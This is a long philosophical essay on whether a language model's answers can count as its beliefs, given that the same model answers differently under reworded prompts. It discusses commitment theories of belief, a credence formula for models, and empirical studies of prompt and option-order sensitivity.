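# Do Inconsistent Answers Show That a Language Model's Statements Are Not Its Beliefs?

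## What is being equated when a model's answer is called its belief?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies offer these models as conversational assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people ask them about medicine, history, and right and wrong. The assistants reply in ordinary declarative sentences, often with reasons. It is natural to report these replies as we would a person's, by saying that the model thinks the treaty dates from 1648 or believes that lying is wrong.

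Philosophers dispute whether such reports are literally true. The dispute is partly about the machines and partly about belief, on which philosophers had no agreed theory even before chatbots existed. One family of theories ties belief closely to speech. According to the commitment view, to believe something is to be committed to it by what one asserts or would sincerely assert. On this view, a language model's stated answers are its beliefs, or very nearly. But the same model may affirm a claim under one wording and deny it under another, which makes it unclear which answer would be its belief.

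### How a model produces an answer

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers: the user's question, the earlier conversation, and any instructions the operator has placed before them. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain the process using the prompt "New Orleans is in". Each token becomes a list of numbers. A long series of computations, called layers, adjusts each list based on the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The program selects a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation to produce the next token.

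The probabilities come from training, which Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) divides into two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it better predicts the next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its replies, so that it answers questions and follows norms such as helpfulness and honesty. Every conversation then starts from the same weights, with no memory of other conversations unless the operator includes them in the prompt. One run on one conversation is an instance of the model. Someone who asks a question on four occasions is normally dealing with four instances, none of which has access to the others' answers.

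Chance enters when the program selects a token. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the selection is a weighted random draw, and a setting called the temperature controls how random it is. If *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for token *i*, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie, and at temperature 1 the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3 as the opening word. About three in ten runs of the same prompt will then open with "No". At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to about 0.84. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the "No" answers should disappear.

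Some variation remains in practice even at temperature 0. Willison (2025) relayed an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that servers process many users' requests together in batches whose size varies with the load, and that this is enough to change the output. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports this variation in two small, older models that were given identical prompts repeatedly. Roughly 24% of gpt-4o-mini's runs and 9% of llama3.1-8b's produced a distinct text. The texts overlapped heavily, so most of the differences were a few words, and replies can differ in wording without contradicting each other. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these disturbances have little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model's answers should therefore vary little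 about the capital of France and more about the nurse, which is the sort of question where people are curious what the model believes.

### Sentence, assertion, belief, internal state

When a model prints "It is wrong for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie" and someone says the model believes this, they are equating four things.

A sentence is a string of words with a meaning, and it can occur without anyone vouching for it. An assertion is a statement that someone puts forward as true, and others may ask that person for their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* credits this distinction to the logician Gottlob Frege and gives the example of a speaker who says that if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street. The speaker has uttered the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is.

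Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud. They used sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Such a sentence could be true, but it is absurd as a sincere statement because asserting something represents the speaker as believing it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. In one version of the test, a woman named Robin made the statement sincerely. In the other, she read the first half off a school worksheet and added the second half as her own comment. Across twelve models, the reading-aloud version raised the share of "this makes sense" verdicts by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the rises were 6 and 15 points. Most of these models can therefore tell someone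 else's assertion from a recitation. This does not show that their own outputs are assertions, and philosophers still disagree about whether a model can assert anything. The commitment view requires that models can, but even if they can, the problem of conflicting answers remains.

Belief is also different from assertion. A liar asserts what he does not believe, and people believe many things they never say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. The commitment view uses the word "sincerely" to exclude the liar's assertions and "would" to include the Muscovite's unspoken belief. On this view, whether a model's answer counts as its belief depends largely on what those words mean when the speaker is a machine.

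Finally, an internal state of the model, a pattern of activity in its network, caused the sentence. That doesn't settle whether the state is a belief about nurses and lies. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions that philosophers commonly place on an internal representation. It must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information in what it does. Researchers can test for both. To find out whether a model represents a noun as singular or plural, they train a small separate program, called a probe, to detect the noun's number from the model's activity. They then erase that information and check whether the model makes more verb agreement errors. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find a similar internal representation of truth, one that marks a claim as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to print.

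The state behind a particular answer may not be of this kind. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that in existing models, the template wrapped around a question influenced the next token's raw scores more than the question itself did. A "Yes" produced this way would depend more on the template than on the question about nurses.

Some philosophers would stop here because they think a token predictor has no beliefs about nurses. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes roughly this view, arguing that since models learn from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they had would be about statistical correlations between tokens. Millière and Buckner reject inferences of this type because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point by noting that evolution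 selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. This reply seems right, but it only removes a reason to deny that models have beliefs and gives no reason to think they do.

### Three accounts of belief

On a representational account, believing *p* means having an inner representation with the content *p* that plays the right causal role in one's thinking and behaviour. To learn what a model believes, one would examine its internal representations.

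In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account, on which to believe *p* is to have a certain pattern of dispositions in behaviour, thought and feeling. The pattern includes readiness to say yes to *p*, surprise if *p* turns out false and reliance on *p* in one's plans.

On a commitment account, believing *p* means being answerable for it, that is, being open to questions and criticisms that bear on whether *p* is true. On the commitment view, this answerability comes from the believer's actual or potential assertions.

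Not every commitment theorist would accept that addition. Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, takes the idea of answerability from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi but argues that it describes a result of believing without explaining what believing is. Singh proposes instead that a believer represents *p* as true and, by an exercise of agency, subjects that representation to the standard that it is correct if and only if *p* is true. On this account, a printed sentence would not be enough for belief.

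The accounts disagree about how an answer relates to a belief. For a representationalist, a sincere answer is an effect of the belief and therefore evidence of it, though evidence can mislead. A dispositionalist treats the answer as one of the belief's many manifestations, and can describe a speaker with a mixed pattern of them as a mixed case. Unstable answers are awkward for both accounts, and Millière and Buckner report that the instability counts against the hypothesis that models have stable states resembling beliefs. On the commitment view, the answer is much closer to being the belief itself, so a bad answer is harder to explain away. But Singh counts Moore's paradox among the puzzles that a commitment account helps to solve, which is a reason not to abandon the view at the first difficulty.

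### One question and five prompts

The following replies are invented. Each comes from a fresh instance of the same model.

| Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|
| Is it wrong for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie? | Yes, it is wrong. The patient is entitled to the truth. |
| Is it acceptable for a nurse to comfort a dying patient with a lie? | Yes, it is acceptable. Kindness matters more at that point. |
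| A nurse tells a dying patient a comforting lie. Is this (A) wrong or (B) acceptable? | A |
| A nurse tells a dying patient a comforting lie. Is this (A) acceptable or (B) wrong? | A |
| You are Rosa, a warm-hearted hospice nurse. Is it wrong to tell a dying patient a comforting lie? | Of course not. I've done it many times. |

In the sense used here, an act is acceptable if and only if it is not wrong, so the plain question and its rewording call for the same judgement. Swapping the letters doesn't change the act being judged. A person who gave the first four replies in one afternoon would have called the act wrong twice and acceptable twice.

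Rosa is a persona, a character that the prompt sets up for the model to speak as. The model has never sat with a patient, so "I've done it many times" is plainly spoken in character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department. He represents his character as asserting this, and nobody in the audience takes him to believe it. Developers also use posttraining to give a model its usual helpful manner, so anyone who discounts Rosa's reply on the same ground needs to explain why that manner is not a part as well.

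We have to rule out chance before treating the table as evidence against anything. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). So a researcher who runs each prompt once and finds a conflict has learned very little. Running each prompt many times and comparing the proportions solves this problem. If the plain question yields "wrong" in 70 of 100 runs and the rewording does in 68, chance explains the gap. If the figures are 70 and 20, the rewording has shifted the probabilities. This is called prompt sensitivity, which is a change in a model's answer when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter to the question.

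*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the two separately. It uses one standard deviation for the spread of a model's answers over ten runs of an unchanged prompt, and another for the spread over thirty variants of the prompt at temperature 0, where sampling should add almost no variation. The variants combine three tones with ten ways of wording a persona, so the second figure mixes the effects of tone and persona wording, which one might want to separate.

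How much of the variation in a model's answers is due to chance depends heavily on what one measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared how much of the variance in models' creative output came from the prompt and how much from repeated sampling. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and sampling for 11%, while for the quantity of output the figures were 4% and 34%. The paper warns that tests that take a single sample risk mistaking noise for an effect of the prompt. That warning also applies to moral and factual questions, though the percentages will not carry over.

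Someone who wants to credit models with beliefs might treat random variation as uncertainty like a person's, since the 0.7 could be read as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Millière and Buckner report difficulties with this reading from work by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street. The proportion of "Yes" answers depends on the temperature, which the user or operator sets. In the nurse example, changing the temperature moves the proportion from 0.7 to 0.84 to 1 with no new evidence and no change in the weights, and confidence should not change that way. The probability of a token is also different from confidence in a claim, since in the table "Yes" to the plain question and "Yes" to the rewording express opposite views.

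### The objection and what hangs on it

The commitment view counts a model's sincere answers as its beliefs. Suppose a model reliably answers "wrong" to one wording of a question and "acceptable" to another. It has then given two sincere answers to the same question, and nothing about either answer makes it the model's real belief. If a further test decides between them, the belief is determined by that test rather than by the answer. According to this objection, the model's answers are therefore not its beliefs.

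This matters outside philosophy because the words people use to judge a speaker presuppose that the speaker believes something. To lie is, roughly, to assert what one believes to be false. An honest speaker says what she believes, and a self-deceived one sincerely says something that conflicts with what, at some level, she believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that evaluators already presume beliefs when they define and measure deception in models. They say earlier work often identifies a model's belief with its response to a single prompt, and they decline to do so. Herrmann and Levinstein have a more everyday concern. Employers may soon let models interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire, and will want to know whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its recommendation.

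Suppose a hospital installs the model from the table. The model tells a patient's family that comforting lies are wrong, and it tells a ward manager, who phrased the question differently, that they are acceptable. To accuse the model of lying to one of them, an auditor has to name the belief that the lie contradicted. If the model has no such belief, the accusation fails, and so does the hospital's defence that the model was honest with both. The auditor could still report that the model's answers depend on phrasing, which is a serious fault in a hospital but one that a test for lying would not detect.

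## Why would anyone hold that belief is what one is prepared to assert?

The hospital's auditor could avoid the difficulty by dropping the commitment view and looking for the model's beliefs somewhere other than its answers. But there are reasons to hold the view, and most of them come from how people talk to one another.

Falvey (2000), in *The Basis of First-Person Authority*, starts from an ordinary exchange. A colleague stopped by his office and asked what he thought of a student's dissertation. Falvey said he believed it was ready to be approved. The colleague asked why he thought so, they discussed it, and the colleague left knowing Falvey's opinion. He took the answer at face value and did not treat it as a symptom, as one might when inferring that a friend is depressed from her disparaging remarks about herself. Both men understood "Why do you think so?" as a question about the dissertation.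 Few people could say why they think that they believe something, and most would find that question aggressive.

This is odd if a belief is a hidden state that its owner reports on, because we often ask people who report things how they know. A commitment theorist can explain it by saying that someone who states his belief is taking a position on the dissertation, so when we ask for his reasons, we are asking for reasons about the dissertation.

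### Making up one's mind

Moran's *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), a summary of his 2001 book, distinguishes two kinds of question that a person can ask about her own mind. She answers a theoretical question by discovering a state that already exists, as when she stops in a doorway and wonders what she was about to do. A deliberative question requires her to make up her mind. If she asks herself what she thinks about her chances of arriving on time, for example, she considers the traffic and the distance rather than herself.

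Philosophers call this transparency: a person answers "Do I believe that *p*?" in the same way as she answers "Is *p* true?" An avowal is a sincere first-person statement of a belief, either as "*p*" or as "I believe that *p*", and Moran uses the word only for statements that meet the transparency condition. On his account, someone who avows a belief is making up her mind about *p*, so she needs no evidence about herself, and her word has an authority that other people's opinions of her lack. *Replies to Critics*, his response to commentators on the book, states explicitly that someone who rationally believes *p* understands that in doing so she commits herself to *p*.

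Moran thinks transparency is a norm for believers, not something logic guarantees, and *Replies to Critics* allows that people may conform to it only in part. Sometimes a person can or must answer the question about her belief in some other way. For example, a woman might notice that she never lends her brother money and conclude that she must believe he is dishonest, although she finds no reason to think so when she considers his conduct.

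Moran holds that "I believe it will rain" is a statement about the speaker's mind as well as the weather, and that she can make it because she has the authority to settle what she believes. He also rejects expressivism, a simpler theory on which the sentence is just a hesitant remark about the weather. If expressivism were right, nobody could know her own mind by avowing a belief.

The account is most convincing when the speaker has not yet made up her mind. But someone who says that Paris is the capital of France made up her mind long ago, and her answer seems to draw on a belief she already had. A commitment theorist can say that she was prepared to assert it all along, but we would then need to explain why she was prepared to.

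### From sincerity to truth

Falvey gives an argument for trusting avowals that does not depend on the speaker deliberating. Suppose a visitor asks where the library is, and someone replies, "I believe the library is two blocks down on the right." The reply ascribes a belief to the speaker, just as "My friend believes the library is two blocks down on the right" ascribes one to the friend. But the reply also tentatively commits the speaker to the library being there, while the sentence about the friend commits the speaker to nothing about its location.

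The view that belief is what one is prepared to assert explains what goes wrong in a Moore-paradoxical sentence such as "I believe the library is two blocks down on the right, but it isn't." The speaker commits herself to a claim in the first half and denies it in the second, so a visitor asking for directions learns nothing about where to go.

Falvey then argues that a person who says "I believe that *p*" expresses the belief that *p*. If she is sincere, she has that belief, and since that is what she said, her statement is true. Sincerity doesn't guarantee that most other assertions are true, since a sincere person can give a visitor wrong directions. Falvey concludes that hearers may accept an avowal of belief as true unless they have reason to think it insincere.

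The argument depends on the word "sincerely". If a sincere speaker is by definition one who says what she believes, it follows that she believes what she sincerely says, but nobody can use this to find out what she believes. The argument also allows that she held the belief before she spoke, in which case her answer would be excellent evidence of the belief but separate from it. The argument therefore gives us a reason to rely on what people say they believe, but showing that belief consists in commitment also requires an account of what a commitment is.

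### Keeping score

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives the most developed account of this view, and *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family* (Labinaz 2018) describes how it works. Brandom treats conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each participant keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including her own. Someone with a doxastic commitment is answerable for a claim, so she must defend it, accept what follows from it, or withdraw it. She is entitled to that commitment if she is justified in holding it. A person who states a wild guess as fact has the commitment but not the entitlement.

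Suppose Anna, a doctor, says at a ward meeting that it is wrong for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie. Her colleague Ben updates his score for her:

- He adds the claim to her commitments.
- He adds whatever follows from it together with her other commitments. Anna has already agreed that a nurse told Mr Hall such a lie yesterday, so she is now committed to saying that the nurse acted wrongly.
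- He checks whether the new commitment rules out anything he previously took her to be entitled to.
- He credits her with entitlement to the further claims that her justified commitments support.
- He assesses her entitlement to the claim itself, by looking for good arguments for it from premises to which she is both committed and entitled.

Anna is entitled to her claim by default, and other people at the meeting may repeat it on her authority. If someone challenges her, she has to give reasons, pass the question to her source, or appeal to something she reliably observed. If she can do none of these, the others may not repeat her claim on her authority until one of them defends it.

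Ben's score depends on which inferences are good, and good inferences vary in strength. Someone committed to the claim that Milan is east of Turin is also committed to the claim that Turin is west of Milan. Someone entitled to say that a match is dry and well made is entitled to say that it will light when struck, although she could turn out to be wrong. Commitment to a claim also removes entitlement to any claim incompatible with it, so a speaker who contradicts herself is entitled to neither of the conflicting claims.

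None of this requires Ben to know what is going on in Anna's head. Brandom has a deeper reason for starting from the game. He thinks it gives sentences their meaning. On his theory, a sentence about nurses and lies means what it does because of what people may infer from it and what they may offer in support of it. If he is right, we can't first identify Anna's belief and then ask whether she would assert it, because whether the belief is about nurses at all depends on its place among the claims that people make and defend. This is the strongest reason for the commitment view, but it depends on Brandom's theory of meaning, which many philosophers reject.

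Brandom's critics also question the score itself. People who say "perhaps", "I guess" or "I firmly believe" commit themselves to different degrees and in different ways. Labinaz argues that Brandom's model cannot account for these differences, and suggests drawing on J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts to do so. Brandom's view seems able to accept that repair. More seriously, Laurier (2009) argues in *Making "Reasons" Explicit* that commitment and entitlement cannot be analogous to obligation and permission, as Brandom says they are, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. If being committed to *p* is not a matter of what one owes other people, it is hard to see how it differs from a tendency to keep saying *p*.

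### Saying yes and being answerable

The commitment view has two versions, because "prepared to assert" can mean two things. On the assent version, believing *p* means being ready to say yes to *p*. On the status version, it means being answerable for *p*, however one later behaves.

The two versions differ in Anna's case. She has said that comforting lies are wrong and agreed that the nurse told one, but when asked, she says the nurse did nothing wrong. On the assent version, she does not believe that the nurse acted wrongly, since she says the opposite. On the status version, she is committed to it anyway until she withdraws one of the claims it follows from. Suppose that by Friday she has forgotten the meeting and would say that comforting lies are fine. On the assent version, she no longer holds her old belief, but on the status version she is still answerable for it, and a colleague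 who remembers the meeting can ask her to defend it or take it back.

Brandom's framework allows for both the assent version and the status version. As Labinaz explains, a scorekeeper distinguishes the commitments a speaker would acknowledge from those she should acknowledge, whether or not she would. The assent version stays close to the commitments she would acknowledge, while the status version covers all those she should.

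Some later philosophers base their accounts on the distinction between commitment and disposition. Akeel Bilgrami holds that beliefs are commitments, and that a person can keep a commitment while failing to behave as it requires, provided she is ready to accept criticism for failing and to try to do better. Annalisa Coliva holds that some beliefs are commitments and others are dispositions. Nicholas Tebben draws a similar distinction, but he thinks that being committed to *p*, which obliges a person to reason as if *p* were true, is a different state from believing *p*, even if most people who are in one are also in the other. A defender of the status version therefore has to show that the standing she describes should count as belief.

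Both versions have problems. The assent version is easy to test by asking, but it counts any change in what a person is ready to say as a change of belief. On the status version, beliefs are more stable, but people have far too many of them. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to every theorem that follows from them, including theorems that nobody has thought of, and it would be strange to say that she believes them all. One could restrict her beliefs to the commitments she acknowledges, but that brings back much of the assent version. The status version also requires a speaker whom other people can hold to a claim. A parrot that says "it's raining" is not such a speaker, and whether a language model is one is an open question.

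### Avowing one thing and acting on another

When Martin is asked whether his drinking is under control, he thinks about it, remembers that he has never missed a day's work, and sincerely says that it is. But he hides bottles behind the boiler, where his wife never looks, and he turned down a better job because it required a medical exam.

Robert Audi, Georges Rey and Eric Funkhouser have all described self-deception as roughly the condition in which a person sincerely avows *p* while another state, which represents not-*p*, guides what he does. This condition is the avowal gap. For Audi, Martin unconsciously believes that his drinking is out of control. For Funkhouser, a self-deceived person falsely believes that he believes *p*. Rey distinguishes avowed attitudes, which show in what people sincerely say, from central attitudes, which combine to produce what they do.

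If any of these philosophers is right, sincerely avowing a belief is not enough for having it in the sense that explains action. Falvey accepts self-deception as an exception to first-person authority, and adds that when an avowal is false, the speaker is usually at fault. But Martin is sincere by any ordinary test, so his case is a problem for the argument that an avowal is true from sincerity alone.

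Martin chose the hiding place with care, and that choice is hard to explain unless he had some view of what his wife would conclude if she found the bottles. This makes it hard to accept that he believes what he says and hides them from fear or habit, as a defender of the assent version could insist.

The status version gives a better reply. When Martin's wife asks, "If it's under control, why are you hiding bottles?", her question has force because he is answerable for his claim that it is under control. Bilgrami would say the bottles are evidence that Martin is failing to live up to his commitment. He still has the commitment, just as a man who breaks a promise has still made it. Moran makes a related point with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler. The gambler has to be realistic about himself as a person with a certain history, and he is also answerable for what he thinks and does.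 He can use either demand to evade the other, which Sartre called bad faith. Martin would be evading his answerability for what he thinks if he only announced, with detached interest, that he seems to be the sort of man who believes he has a drinking problem.

But the reply does not get rid of the other state. We can use that state to predict what Martin will do when his doctor offers him a blood test, and prediction is one of the main reasons people talk about beliefs. It is sensible to follow Rey and Coliva in accepting two kinds of belief, or belief-like state, one of which is commitment. The commitment view then no longer covers everything people call belief, but it can still be right about the kind people express in sincere assertions. This is the kind at issue when someone calls a model's answer its belief.

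Martin's conduct conflicts with what he avows, but his avowal is settled, since he tells his wife, his doctor and his employer the same thing. Every reply above assumes a settled avowal. The hospital's model lacks one, because it avowed one thing to the family and the opposite to the manager.

### A formula for language models

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the most explicit definition of belief by assent for language models. They first explain how a model could have beliefs at all. They assume that its internal states represent the world, and say that such a state is a belief if its standard of correctness is truth. For example, someone who wrongly believes that he is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not.

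Pretraining doesn't hold a model's states to a standard of truth. In a model that has only been pretrained, a state does its job if it helps predict the text, whether or not it is true. But Hofweber and colleagues think that if the human ratings in posttraining reward truthfulness, the model's states can acquire truth as a standard and so become beliefs. They worry, though, that people who rate replies reward what they believe to be true.

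Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection as a way to get from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens to its credences in claims. The method is to ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and measure how probable it makes a yes.

They reach their definition by correcting two simpler ones, and some invented numbers show why. Let *p* be the claim that it is wrong for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie, and suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50. Taking 0.50 as the credence would be too low, because the model might also assent with "Yeah" or "Indeed". If these other forms of assent have a combined probability of 0.10, the total is 0.60. In general,

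as(*p*) = Σ P(*s* | Is it the case that *p*?), summed over all assenting replies *s*.

But 0.60 is still too low. Suppose that dissenting replies, whose total is ds(*p*), have a probability of 0.20, and that the remaining 0.20 goes to replies such as a refusal to discuss ethics. A refusal is not a sign of doubt about *p*, so the definition leaves it out and compares assent with dissent alone:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75

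For practical purposes, Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no". If "no" accounts for 0.10 of the dissent in this example, the shortcut gives 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83. They say the accuracy of this approximation for a given model is an empirical question.

They also leave out the expression of certainty in replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*" and count only the affirmation of *p*. A speaker ought to say she is sure only if her credence is high. Counting expressions of certainty towards the credence would make it harder to check whether a model's professed confidence matches its actual confidence.

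This definition is a numerical form of the assent version of the commitment view. The credence doesn't depend on whether the model could defend *p* or whether anyone holds the model to *p*. The definition does avoid the difficulty about temperature, because changing that setting doesn't change the credence as long as one calculates it from the model's own probabilities, before the temperature adjustment.

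Whether the number measures strength of belief is less clear. Hofweber and colleagues call a belief stronger when it is harder to give up in the face of new evidence or conflicting beliefs. They find it natural to suppose that a model more likely to say yes believes more strongly, but the formula doesn't ensure that a credence of 0.95 will survive a counterargument better than one of 0.75. Researchers could test whether higher credences are harder to give up, and the definition would be much more persuasive if they were.

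Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their account is also limited to what they call "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's responses to questions. If a model lies about what it believes, the formula still computes its credences from those answers. To describe lying, one would need a way to identify a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces, and they consider it unclear whether anyone can do this. The formula therefore can't give the hospital's auditor a belief to compare with the model's answers.

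A model's credences can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose someone asks the same model whether a comforting lie is *not* wrong, and assent comes to 0.45 and dissent to 0.30. The credence in not-*p* is then 0.60. Added to the 0.75 for *p*, this gives 1.35, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave this requirement out of their definition and treat it as a norm of rationality, which a believer can violate and still be a believer. Norms of rationality do not apply to a toaster, so it cannot be irrational, but a person with contradictory beliefs can be, and so can a suitably trained model.

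Their argument that the norm applies comes from the philosopher James Joyce and uses the Brier score, a measure of inaccuracy. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). If comforting lies are wrong, the model's credences of 0.75 and 0.60 score (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.60)², or about 0.42. If they are not wrong, the score is about 0.72. Credences of 0.575 and 0.425, which add up to 1, would score about 0.36 and 0.66 in the same two cases. They are closer to the truth either way, so a model that aims at truth has a reason to prefer them. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whichever claims turn out to be true.

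A failure to meet the norm is still hard to interpret. Developers pretrain models on text full of contradictions, so a model might contradict itself because it learned that text well. Hofweber and colleagues admit that they cannot easily tell whether a current model has failed to be rational or has succeeded in learning incoherent data. They therefore point to experiments with models trained from scratch on partly artificial text, where the experimenters can control how incoherent the text is. In those experiments, the models' probabilities appeared to track the degree of incoherence in the text.

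The definition also fixes the wording of the question. The formula uses only "Is it the case that *p*?", though one can ask about the same claim in many other ways. Hofweber and colleagues call their method completely general because this question can be asked about any claim. Even within that wording, *p* has to appear as a particular sentence. If an act is acceptable exactly when it is not wrong, then "Is it the case that a comforting lie is wrong?" and "Is it the case that a comforting lie is not acceptable?" ask about the same claim. A model could give 0.75 for one and 0.40 for the other, and the formula would assign two credences to that claim.

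## How much do answers change when only the wording or the order of options changes?

The model that held credences of 0.75 and 0.40 in the same claim was hypothetical. Researchers measure how much real models' answers change by rewording a question, reordering its options or changing the prompt's layout, then comparing the replies. The size of the change depends on the model, the question and how the researcher reads the reply.

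### Early results

Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that formatting choices that don't change a prompt's meaning affect models' performance. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) summarises three 2024 studies of political questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, a list of statements to agree or disagree with, and found that a model's answers depended on how the prompt told it to choose one of the listed options. Haller and colleagues paraphrased statements from the same test and found that some paraphrases turned agreement into disagreement. Ceron and colleagues used statements from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. They found that larger models answered reworded statements more consistently than smaller ones, but still gave inconsistent answers, especially when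 the rewording reversed the meaning.

*The Generation Gap* (2024) reports the effect of eight prompts on answers to 249 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about what people value. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions. But on 68.1% of them at least six of the eight prompts produced the same answer, and on 95.5% more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it. Much of the inconsistency was therefore like the difference between trusting one's neighbours "completely" and "somewhat", which we would hardly call a contradiction in a person.

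*Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, from the European AI research network ELLIS, reports that 43 models' answers to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey depended on the order and labels of the options, and that the models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), correcting for order and label effects moves models' survey answers towards an even split between the options. A model that split its answers evenly would have no answer that anyone could call its belief. However, the Census Bureau mostly asks about things a language model doesn't have, such as housing, work and income, so it isn't very surprising that the answers depended on the letters.

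### Questions about values and politics

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran a larger test with 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They paraphrased the questions, added typing errors, reversed the options and made several other changes. Nine models answered each version 25 times, giving 167,400 responses in total. Rupprecht and colleagues call a model fully robust on a question if its 25 answers to the changed version have exactly the same distribution as its 25 answers to the original.

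When the options were reversed, Gemini-1.5-Pro was fully robust on 69% of the questions and Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, on 50%. A Llama model with 8 billion weights was fully robust on 8%, and one with 1 billion on none. Size was not the only factor, since Mistral-7B reached 68%. All nine models chose an option more often when it was last in the list than when it was first. The increase ranged from 5% in the steadiest model to about twentyfold in the least steady. Paraphrasing also changed some of the answers of all nine models.

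Full robustness is hard to achieve because a model can fail the test by chance. Suppose a model picks "trust completely" with probability 0.9 and "trust somewhat" with probability 0.1, whatever the order of the options. Two sets of 25 runs will contain exactly the same number of each answer only about 19% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models also answered more randomly when asked the identical question again, so some of their failures are noise. The preference for the last option is harder to attribute to noise because all nine models showed it.

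Huang and colleagues separated the effects of wording from chance variation in four fairly small models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They used 239 political statements, one of which says that event organisers should be able to ask for a vaccination certificate at the door. They changed the grammar of the statements but kept the meaning, for example by putting a sentence into the passive or beginning it with "It is the vaccination certificate that". The models rated their agreement with each version thirty times on a scale from 1 to 7.

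This design separates the variance in ratings due to the issue, the wording and repeated sampling. AS is the part due to wording, and two wordings of the same statement typically differ by √(2 × AS) points. For the "It is the certificate that" rewrite, AS was 0.76 in Gemma-3-4B, or about 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, and 0.18 in Qwen3-14B, or 0.6 points. Repeated sampling moved Gemma-3-4B's ratings by less than half a point, and changing the issue moved them by more than two. Its ratings therefore depended mostly on the statement's content, but the grammar also had a real effect.

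A shift of one point may leave a model on the same side of an issue. Huang and colleagues count a flip only when a model clearly takes a side on both versions and the two sides conflict. Each model's flip rate was between 0% and 3.5% for the rewrite that caused the fewest flips and between 14% and 27% for the one that caused the most. The rewrites that caused the most flips reversed the statement's meaning, so a flip on one of these means that the model agreed with both a statement and its negation, or rejected both, much like the model in the invented table that called the comforting lie both wrong and acceptable.

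In both families, the larger model flipped less often, but it also took a clear side less often. Gemma-3-4B took a clear side on nearly every statement, and Gemma-3-12B on slightly more than half. A pair of statements counts only if the model takes a clear side on both, so a model that stays near the middle has fewer chances to contradict itself.

### Option order in newer and smaller models

On average, the order of the options seems to matter little in newer models. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (*AuAu*, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for authoritarian attitudes. They used 15 questionnaires that social scientists had written for people. When they reversed the order of the options, the share of authoritarian answers rose by an average of 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.13.

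Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a much larger effect in Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights. They prompted or further trained the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or conservatives. Reversing the order of the options moved the mean answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, toward the options listed later. On a question with four options, that is a little over half the distance between adjacent options.

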